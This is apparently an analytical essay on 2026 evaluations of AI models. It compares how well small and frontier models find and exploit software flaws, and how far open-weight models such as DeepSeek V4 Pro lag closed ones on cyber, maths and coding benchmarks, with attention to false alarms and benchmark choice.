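GPT-OSS-120b did best of the eight models on the OpenBSD flaw but misjudged the harmless program, while Qwen3 32B, the worst on OpenBSD, usually judged that program correctly. Fort concludes that no model is best at cybersecurity in general. Some of the change in rankings between the two tests may be chance, since each OpenBSD grade comes from a single answer. Fort tested some models repeatedly on the harmless program, and OpenAI's o4-mini was right in one of three tries.

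Fort also reports that small models beat most of the large ones on the harmless program. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he first ran that test in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 has since passed it. He also counts every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as a failure in his summary, but marks three of them as partly or borderline correct in his appendix.

Fort was explicit about the tests' limits. Isolating the function and adding hints made the results an upper bound on what the same models would do in an autonomous search. He had asked them to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and many of the answers were plausible, but nobody had built or run an exploit. None of the models proposed the solution Mythos Preview had used for the main practical obstacle. Fort claimed that cheap models can do much of the work of recognising and analysing flaws once a good system has narrowed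 the search. He did not deny that Mythos Preview was very capable.

Others drew broader conclusions from his results. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* treats the eight detections as ending any claim that only frontier models have this capability. It also calls all eight models open-weight, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is not. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, new studies suggested that even small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had displayed. But Fort had tested small models on two of the flaws Anthropic had presented, and most of the models did poorly on one. The Decoder article later allows that Mythos Preview may still lead in building exploits. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security,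 the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model. He wrote that the model needed more scaffolding but was "just as good".

### False alarms

A model that calls every function vulnerable will find every flaw. After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran it himself. Six models each looked at the flawed version three times and at the repaired version three times. (A seventh, Gemma 4 31B, did not complete all its runs.)

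The six models reported a vulnerability in the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong about the repaired code every time, often because they argued that a length could be negative when its data type ruled that out. Codestral was wrong twice and Qwen3 32B once. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs.

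The consequences for a real search depend on how rare flaws are. Let p be the share of functions that are flawed, s the chance that a model flags a flawed function, and f the chance that it flags a sound one. The share of alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that one function in a thousand is flawed, and take s = 1 and f = 2/3 from Fort's runs. Among a million functions, the model would flag all 1,000 flawed ones and about 666,000 of the 999,000 sound ones, so about one alarm in 667 would be real. If checking an alarm took ten minutes, a reviewer would need about 111 hours to find each real flaw. A model that flagged every function would do only slightly worse, with one real alarm in a thousand.

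If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about 9% of the alarms would be real. For half to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Three runs are too few to show a rate that low. Even GPT-OSS-120b's perfect record is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63% on this function.

The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be very different from two in three. The repaired function is unusually easy to mistake for a vulnerable one, since it still copies data from the network into a small fixed space and is safe only because of the added check. Most functions look less suspicious, which would lower the rate. Fort also thinks his prompt made the models more likely to report flaws, and another prompt might produce fewer false alarms. The 100% detection rate is also unlikely to hold, because many flaws are subtler than the FreeBSD one. The calculation shows how badly a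 scan could go at the measured rates, but it can't be used to predict the results of a particular scan.

Fort answers that a complete system has to filter out such errors, which he sees as support for his view that the system matters more than the model. Anthropic's harness had such a filter. Mythos Preview could run the program and use a tool that detects memory errors, so it could confirm many suspected flaws by causing a crash, while the small models had only the text of the function.

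### Searching files and whole codebases

Later tests gave models more code to search. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. It gave each model the whole file containing the OpenBSD or FreeBSD flaw and asked it to find the vulnerability, with eight runs per model and file. This was closer to Anthropic's procedure, in which each copy of the model focused on one file.

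In those 80 runs, no model described either flaw completely, and only three runs named the right function as the main problem. The scoring was strict, though. In seven of eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 first reported something else, then corrected itself and named the right function, which would have led a patient reviewer to the flaw.

When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the results improved unevenly. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the FreeBSD mechanism in every run. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 gave all three parts of the explanation once in eight tries, and Gemini missed the flaw all eight times. DeepSeek R1 once described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe. The experiment supports Fort's caveat that isolating the function makes the task much easier. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so the experiment doesn't measure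 the gap between it and these models. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and it is unknown how often Mythos Preview would find the flaw in eight attempts on the same file.

Another security company got much better results from one of the same models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in three of three runs each. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, used an open-source coding agent. It had the model divide a file into chunks, then assigned each chunk to a separate copy that could consult the rest of the code. The model therefore did the narrowing that Fort had done by hand. Vidoc did not report how many false alarms came from the other chunks, and the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks.

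Opus 4.6 went from no successes in eight whole-file runs on the OpenBSD flaw to three in three when the workflow changed, so a failure in one harness is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. The model still mattered, however. In Vidoc's workflow, GPT-5.4 also found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but it missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. On two of the other three cases Vidoc tried, both models succeeded only partially.

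AISLE then built a simple scanner, nano-analyzer, to test its own argument. As Fort describes it in *System Over Model*, the scanner sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds. During the review, it can search the rest of the code for text, but it never runs the program.

Given the whole FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. For the three models that had also taken part in the earlier test, detections fell from nine of nine to six of nine, and false alarms fell from four of nine to one. The extra review evidently removed some false alarms but also some real detections. If one item in a thousand were flawed, about 1.3% of alarms would be real at the new rates for all six models, compared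 with 0.15% before. The true share may be lower, because the test counted only alarms about this flaw, and a scanner can raise false alarms about anything else in the file.

The full scan of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, better shows the practical burden. It covered about 35,000 files and left hundreds of suspected flaws after automatic review. AISLE used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

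So a small model can find new flaws in a large codebase when a system points it at every file and something stronger checks the best candidates. This considerably supports AISLE's position on discovery. But Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) makes a similar case for the harness, based on a researcher's own workflow for commercial models.

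### Tests that included Mythos Preview

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc compared other models with Anthropic's published findings, but a few organisations could run Mythos Preview itself. One was XBOW, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses in a customer's systems) and had early access from Anthropic. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's benchmark of web applications with known flaws. A model passes a case only if it proves that it can exploit the flaw, so false alarms don't add to its score.

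Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither had the source code, and 55% fewer when both did. In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview's advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was modest when both models took the same number of actions and much clearer when both generated the same amount of text. At equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model, because another model could make more attempts. The comparisons by actions, text and cost all use the same benchmark, and a reader could take any one of them as the size of the gap.

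*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how well models can exploit software flaws that have already been found. The study gave models 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the repair for each. Every model had 300 turns, and automatic checks graded how far it progressed, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running code of its own choosing. Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, and access to Mythos Preview came through a collaboration agreement.

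The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes. In the main setup, none of them reached the top level on any flaw, while Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of 41. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own harness. A benchmark that measured only crashes would not have shown most of this gap. Without human hints, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

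These results are consistent with the assessment in Semgrep's *Mythos* that the model improved most at creating exploits. They do not measure how well it finds flaws, since *ExploitBench* gives the model the flaw's location.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran broader tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried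 no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

About two weeks later, AISI published results for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Schneier's headline presented this as equality at finding vulnerabilities. But the network simulation tests how well a model chains together many steps of an attack, so similar results on it are weak evidence about how well the models find unknown flaws in source code. Ten attempts per model were also too few to distinguish the models unless they were very far apart. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

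Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains another weakness in the comparison. Some of the early evaluations used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Glasswing's participants received in April was stronger. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and that difference alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). But no other model had completed the second simulation, which also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

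Epoch AI concluded that the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, based partly on a composite index of cyber benchmarks, where the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI considered the size of the lead in finding vulnerabilities unclear, and it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code.

### curl and Firefox

The two most discussed results from real software projects disagree. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. SecurityWeek credited it in a headline with finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, considered it as good as elite security researchers.

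Mythos Preview had much less to find in curl than in Firefox. Curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Firefox is far larger and does many more things that could go wrong. Epoch AI suggests that earlier tools had already found the curl flaws that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That may be true, but those tools had not found every flaw. AISLE says that its own system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos Preview scan. This result favours AISLE's system on curl but does not show which underlying model is better.

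Neither case included another model working on the same code with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues mention that Mozilla had already received 112 genuine bugs found with Opus 4.6, so the Firefox total should not be compared with a baseline of zero. Epoch AI's larger count, across 21 organisations, also lacks a comparison with another model on the same budget. The organisations' reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and a large search with an older model might also have found many of these flaws.

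### Equal detection and unequal ability

All eight small models flagged the FreeBSD function, but their grades on the OpenBSD flaw ranged from A+ to F. The FreeBSD test was saturated, so it could not reveal such differences, and passing it does not show that a small model equals Mythos Preview. AISLE's result refutes a claim that only a frontier model could recognise the FreeBSD flaw. It does not show how the models compare at searching a codebase, rejecting sound code or building exploits. On building exploits, the tests that included Mythos Preview found a large gap.

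Fort argues that the gap in building exploits matters less for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws. For a company scanning its own code, a cheap model in a well-designed system may be enough. But the ability to build exploits also helps a model find flaws. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives partly to this ability, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This saves human reviewers the work of checking each suspected flaw themselves.

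Anthropic's results also do not establish that Mythos Preview leads outside security. A claim that it leads in law or medicine would need evidence from those fields. There is some reason to expect a wider lead. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for its security skills and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Scores in different domains also tend to rise together. But even within security, Mythos Preview's lead in finding a website's flaws did not extend to judging whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site. When XBOW tested models on that judgment, Ziegler reports, accuracy was 77.8% for Mythos Preview, 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model for which XBOW had tuned the prompts. Mythos Preview tended to apply the safety rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their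 purpose.

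## One open-weight model and several estimates of its lag

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Over the next three months, estimates of its lag behind the leading closed models (those with private parameters) ranged from about two to about eight months. An evaluator expresses a capability gap as a lag by finding the earlier model that V4 Pro matches and counting the months between the two releases.

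The estimates come from three organisations. DeepSeek published its results in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). CAISI (2026), a US government centre, ran its own tests in April and also reinterpreted DeepSeek's results. In July, AISI, the British institute, added its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | V4 Pro compared with closed models | Lag |
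|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Reasoning benchmarks, in DeepSeek's own words | ahead of GPT-5.2, slightly behind GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | about level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months, by inference |
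| CAISI's suite of five domains | about level with GPT-5 | about 8 months |

### The benchmarks DeepSeek chose

DeepSeek's main comparison covers 22 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agentic work, and Opus 4.6 has scores on 21 of them. V4 Pro scored higher on eight of those and lower on thirteen, but eight of the thirteen deficits were under two points. Each model had some of the largest leads. V4 Pro scored 89.8 to Opus 4.6's 75.3 on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, while Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 to V4 Pro's 83.5 on a test of retrieving details from very long texts.

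CAISI took these results to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, claims less. It places the model above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were then between four and six months old, and marginally below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. On that basis it puts the lag at about 3 to 6 months. The same scores can support both estimates, depending on whether one counts back to the models V4 Pro nearly matched or to those it had overtaken.

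DeepSeek's lag estimate of "3 to 6 months" appears in a paragraph about reasoning benchmarks. The paragraphs on knowledge, agentic work and long documents give no lag in months. Readers nevertheless applied the figure to the whole model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire quotes it as an admission about V4, calls it broadly consistent with a US lead of roughly seven months over China, and argues that American export controls are working. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) also applies it to the whole model and adds that the lag "feels further".

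A developer's choice of benchmarks can make its model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of five points. If one model's developer publishes only the half of the benchmarks on which its model did better, readers will see an average lead of about four points, even though every published score is correct.

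DeepSeek published more losses to Opus 4.6 than wins, so it did not report only favourable results. But a developer can also select benchmarks by domain, perhaps unintentionally. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and agentic work, then trained V4 to imitate more than ten of them. A company naturally tests the abilities it has worked on, so its benchmarks are likely to favour its model's strengths even if it publishes every result. DeepSeek's comparison included no cyber benchmark and no abstract visual puzzles, and V4 Pro later did badly in both areas.

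The company's internal tests show how much the choice of tasks matters. On 30 assignments in Chinese from fields such as finance, education and law, human judges who did not know which model wrote each answer rated V4 Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a higher score for Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA, a public benchmark of professional work. Language may explain the difference. DeepSeek also collected about 200 coding tasks from its engineers and kept 30. V4 Pro passed 67% of these and Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task.

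### CAISI's nine benchmarks

CAISI published the following scores, after choosing a reasoning level for each model on the test. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. PortBench asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. FrontierScience contains olympiad problems and research-level questions, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The three mathematics tests come from competitions.

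| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
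| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| All five | Overall ability (Elo points) | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, by one to five points. It is behind on the other five. The deficit is one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified, but 14 on the cyber test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. (The two software tests disagree for reasons that belong to the next section.)

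V4 Pro's overall score is 199 points below Opus 4.6's. CAISI calculated the overall scores using item response theory, on a scale where 200 points correspond to a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro should have about a 25% chance. If Opus 4.6 has a 90% chance, V4 Pro should have about a 75% chance.

No single benchmark in the table shows a threefold lead for Opus 4.6. Its widest lead in odds is on ARC-AGI-2, where the odds are 63 to 37 for Opus 4.6 and 46 to 54 for V4 Pro, a twofold difference. This is partly because the threefold figure applies to single tasks, while a benchmark score averages over easy and hard ones. For example, if Opus 4.6 had a 90% chance on one task and a 10% chance on another, it would average 50%. With a third of the odds on each, V4 Pro would have chances of about 75% and 4%, and would average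 39%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only about 1.5. CAISI also fitted its capability trend to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, while the table has only nine benchmarks.

On the mathematics tests alone, V4 Pro would appear to have overtaken Opus 4.6 and to have almost no lag behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro. But every score is 90% or higher, so the tests are close to saturated.

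Judged only by the cyber test, V4 Pro would look much weaker. It scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small version of GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge are about five times as high. The mathematics and cyber evaluators would each be right about their own domain, but wrong to generalize beyond it.

### How the suite decides the answer

CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test therefore each count as much as the three mathematics tests together. Simple averages, though cruder than CAISI's method, illustrate the effect. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 7.7 percentage points when each domain has equal weight and by 4.8 when each of the nine benchmarks does. Leaving out the cyber and abstract-reasoning domains reduces the domain-weighted lead to 2.4 points.

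No weighting of the benchmarks is correct for every purpose. A government body concerned with cyberattacks has good reason to give cybersecurity a fifth of the total weight, but a publisher looking for a model to edit manuscripts does not. The nine benchmarks also leave out abilities that DeepSeek tested. Adding long-document tests would hurt V4 Pro, but adding factual recall would help it, since it scored 57.9 on SimpleQA-Verified in DeepSeek's comparison and Opus 4.6 scored 46.2.

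The overall score also assumes that each model has a single ability. CAISI used the simplest version of item response theory, which ranks models that attempted the same tasks by the weighted share they solved, regardless of which ones. V4 Pro's strength in mathematics and weakness in cyber therefore offset each other. The score is misleading for a single domain, because it implies that V4 Pro should score lower than Opus 4.6 on the competition problems, when in fact it scored higher. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, which is a fair reason if the aim is one summary figure.

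The suite is better evidence than a developer's own selection partly because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, but the overall score uses the whole suite. The choice of which domains to include can still introduce bias.

Two of the benchmarks were not public. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, and at most a few outside parties had access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro trailed by the most on these two tests, which fits a broader pattern. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models about 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model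 to reach each one.

The analysis suggests that developers of open models either fail to remove benchmark material from their training data or optimise for well-known tests. It also gives a more innocent explanation, that testers often keep private questions secret by running Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse. That explanation is less plausible for CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model itself on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

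The secrecy of some tests cannot explain all of V4 Pro's deficits either. V4 Pro was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is not one of the two tests that CAISI describes as held out. Its worst results came on puzzles, cyber challenges and a long programming task, so the type of task may matter as much as whether the test was public, but nine benchmarks are too few to separate the two causes.

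### Objections to the eight-month figure

DeepSeek and CAISI report different gaps even on a benchmark they both use. On SWE-Bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, a gap of 0.2 points, while CAISI reports 74% and 79%, a gap of five points. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, the harness and the token budget. It capped each attempt at 500,000 tokens, weighted by type, whereas DeepSeek allowed V4 Pro up to 500 steps in its own harness.

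CAISI used the same agent harness and budget for every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, though a harness can suit one model better than another. DeepSeek's testing has the opposite problem, since DeepSeek built the harness itself and wrote a special prompt to get deeper mathematical reasoning from V4 Pro. The difference on SWE-Bench Verified shows that test conditions explain some of the gap between the two-month and eight-month estimates, but not how much.

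The table's only cyber score is less reliable than it looks because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest. That estimate assumes that a single number can describe V4 Pro's ability, which is doubtful.

Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. CAISI had not described the test in detail when it published the evaluation, though it planned to. Keeping a test private protects against contamination, but it requires readers to trust the tester. Some will hesitate because CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When NIST announced CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates".

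An evaluator with a political interest can still measure correctly, and DeepSeek has a commercial interest in its own results. CAISI published the tests that V4 Pro won and reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks with usable cost data. Across the seven, V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved.

The eight-month estimate is less exact than the ability scores suggest. The margin of ±28 points for V4 Pro presumably reflects uncertainty about its ability on the benchmarks CAISI used. It doesn't cover the choice of domains, which alone changes Opus 4.6's lead by a factor of three on the averages above. The result is best understood as a reasonable estimate for one broad suite. It is much stronger evidence about general capability than the mathematics scores alone, and it shows that V4 Pro's near-equality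 with Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks did not extend to everything.

### Short cyber tasks and a long attack

AISI's study covers one domain in more depth. It compared models on 70 short cyber tasks, chosen from a full set of 96 to allow comparison with older results. Eighteen of the 70 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, eight require an expert with at least ten years of experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

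V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI then tested the models on the simulated 32-step corporate network attack it had used for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had ten runs with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be at least seven months, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months doesn't really describe it.

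The network attack exposed a weakness that the short tasks did not. AISI has fewer such simulations, so it treats this result as weaker evidence, though results on its other networks were broadly consistent. A model that stalls may lack the cyber skill for the next step or be unable to carry out a long plan. In the second case, the larger gap partly reflects general agentic ability. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so its results probably understate what they can do.

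AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but V4 Pro's tokens are much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker or tester with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The results don't show how V4 Pro would do on an equal budget. More attempts would help only if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the step that usually stops it.

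One of the study's stated limits is that it covers only cyber, so "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". This is stricter than necessary, because performance is correlated across domains and a model's cyber results do carry a little information about its other abilities. But it is a sound rule for using a figure like "five months". In CAISI's table, V4 Pro is well behind Opus 4.6 in cyber but ahead of it in mathematics, and no one could have deduced the mathematics result from the cyber result.

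### Kimi K3 and an overall score from one benchmark

The two government institutes jointly tested the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test on which Mythos Preview had stood out. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it on 20 on average.

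On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

The assessment also gives each model an overall cyber score. For other models, this score draws on tasks from several areas of cyber, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted limited what UK AISI and CAISI could run. They disclose this and give the score a wider margin of error. The wider margin accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The tests of Mythos Preview showed how different those two skills can be. The network results put the three groups of models in the same order,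 which offers some support for the ranking.

The Decoder suggests why a model with strong general scores might be weak at exploits. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on those outputs would see few examples of such work. If this is right, general scores, which usually track cyber scores, would overstate Kimi K3's skill at exploits. The accusation is unproven, and nobody has tested the explanation. The institutes had also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison included abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

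### From a capability gap to a number of months

Broad indices give shorter lags than CAISI's suite. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a narrower test of visual reasoning, in which models interpret photographs of furniture being assembled.

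Epoch's 8-point gap is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. CAISI placed V4 Pro near GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the newest US model in its comparison. The two organisations therefore nearly agree on the distance between models, but one's estimate of the lag is twice the other's. Some of this difference may arise because Epoch's figure is an average over several open models and several months. The rest probably comes from how each organisation converts ability into time.

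That conversion is sensitive to small differences. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 (August 2025) has an index value of 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) has 153.5. An open model at 149.9 would be matched to GPT-5, but one at 150.1 would be matched to Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later, unless another closed model lay in between. The index values are much less precise than that. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released four days before V4 Pro, has a value of 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the values for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the error is probably common to all models, so comparisons between them are likely to be more precise than the interval suggests.

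A lag also doesn't show how many points ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models improve suddenly, the gap in points grows at once, but the lag of existing open models stays the same. The improvement affects the lag only later, if open models take a long time to reach the new level.

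Even a single benchmark score can produce two estimates of a model's lag. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a reader asked what a hypothetical ARC-AGI-2 score of 40% for V4 Pro would mean. Under the threshold method, that score would put V4 Pro about five months behind the first closed models to pass the highest thresholds it reached, and eight or nine months behind the first to pass the lower ones. Both lags would enter the analysis as separate data points.

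All of these estimates for V4 Pro describe the April preview. According to NVIDIA (2026), DeepSeek replaced the preview with a new version on 13 August. The new version needs its own tests before anyone can say how far behind it is.

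## Software engineering: passing tests and doing the work

CAISI's two software engineering tests both ranked GPT-5.5 first, followed by Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, but the gaps between the models were larger on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. In that order, the models scored 81%, 79%, 74% and 73% on SWE-bench Verified, and 78%, 60%, 44% and 41% on PortBench.

The four models scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench. Similar SWE-bench Verified scores therefore don't establish that the models are nearly equal at programming.

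### How SWE-bench Verified works

Users report faults in a software project by opening an issue. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, which is a request for the project's maintainers to merge a patch (a set of edits to the code) into the main version. Each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it.

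The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Two sets of tests then run on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, so it catches patches that break something else. The model has no access to the tests. It solves the problem only if its patch passes all of them, and nobody reviews the code.

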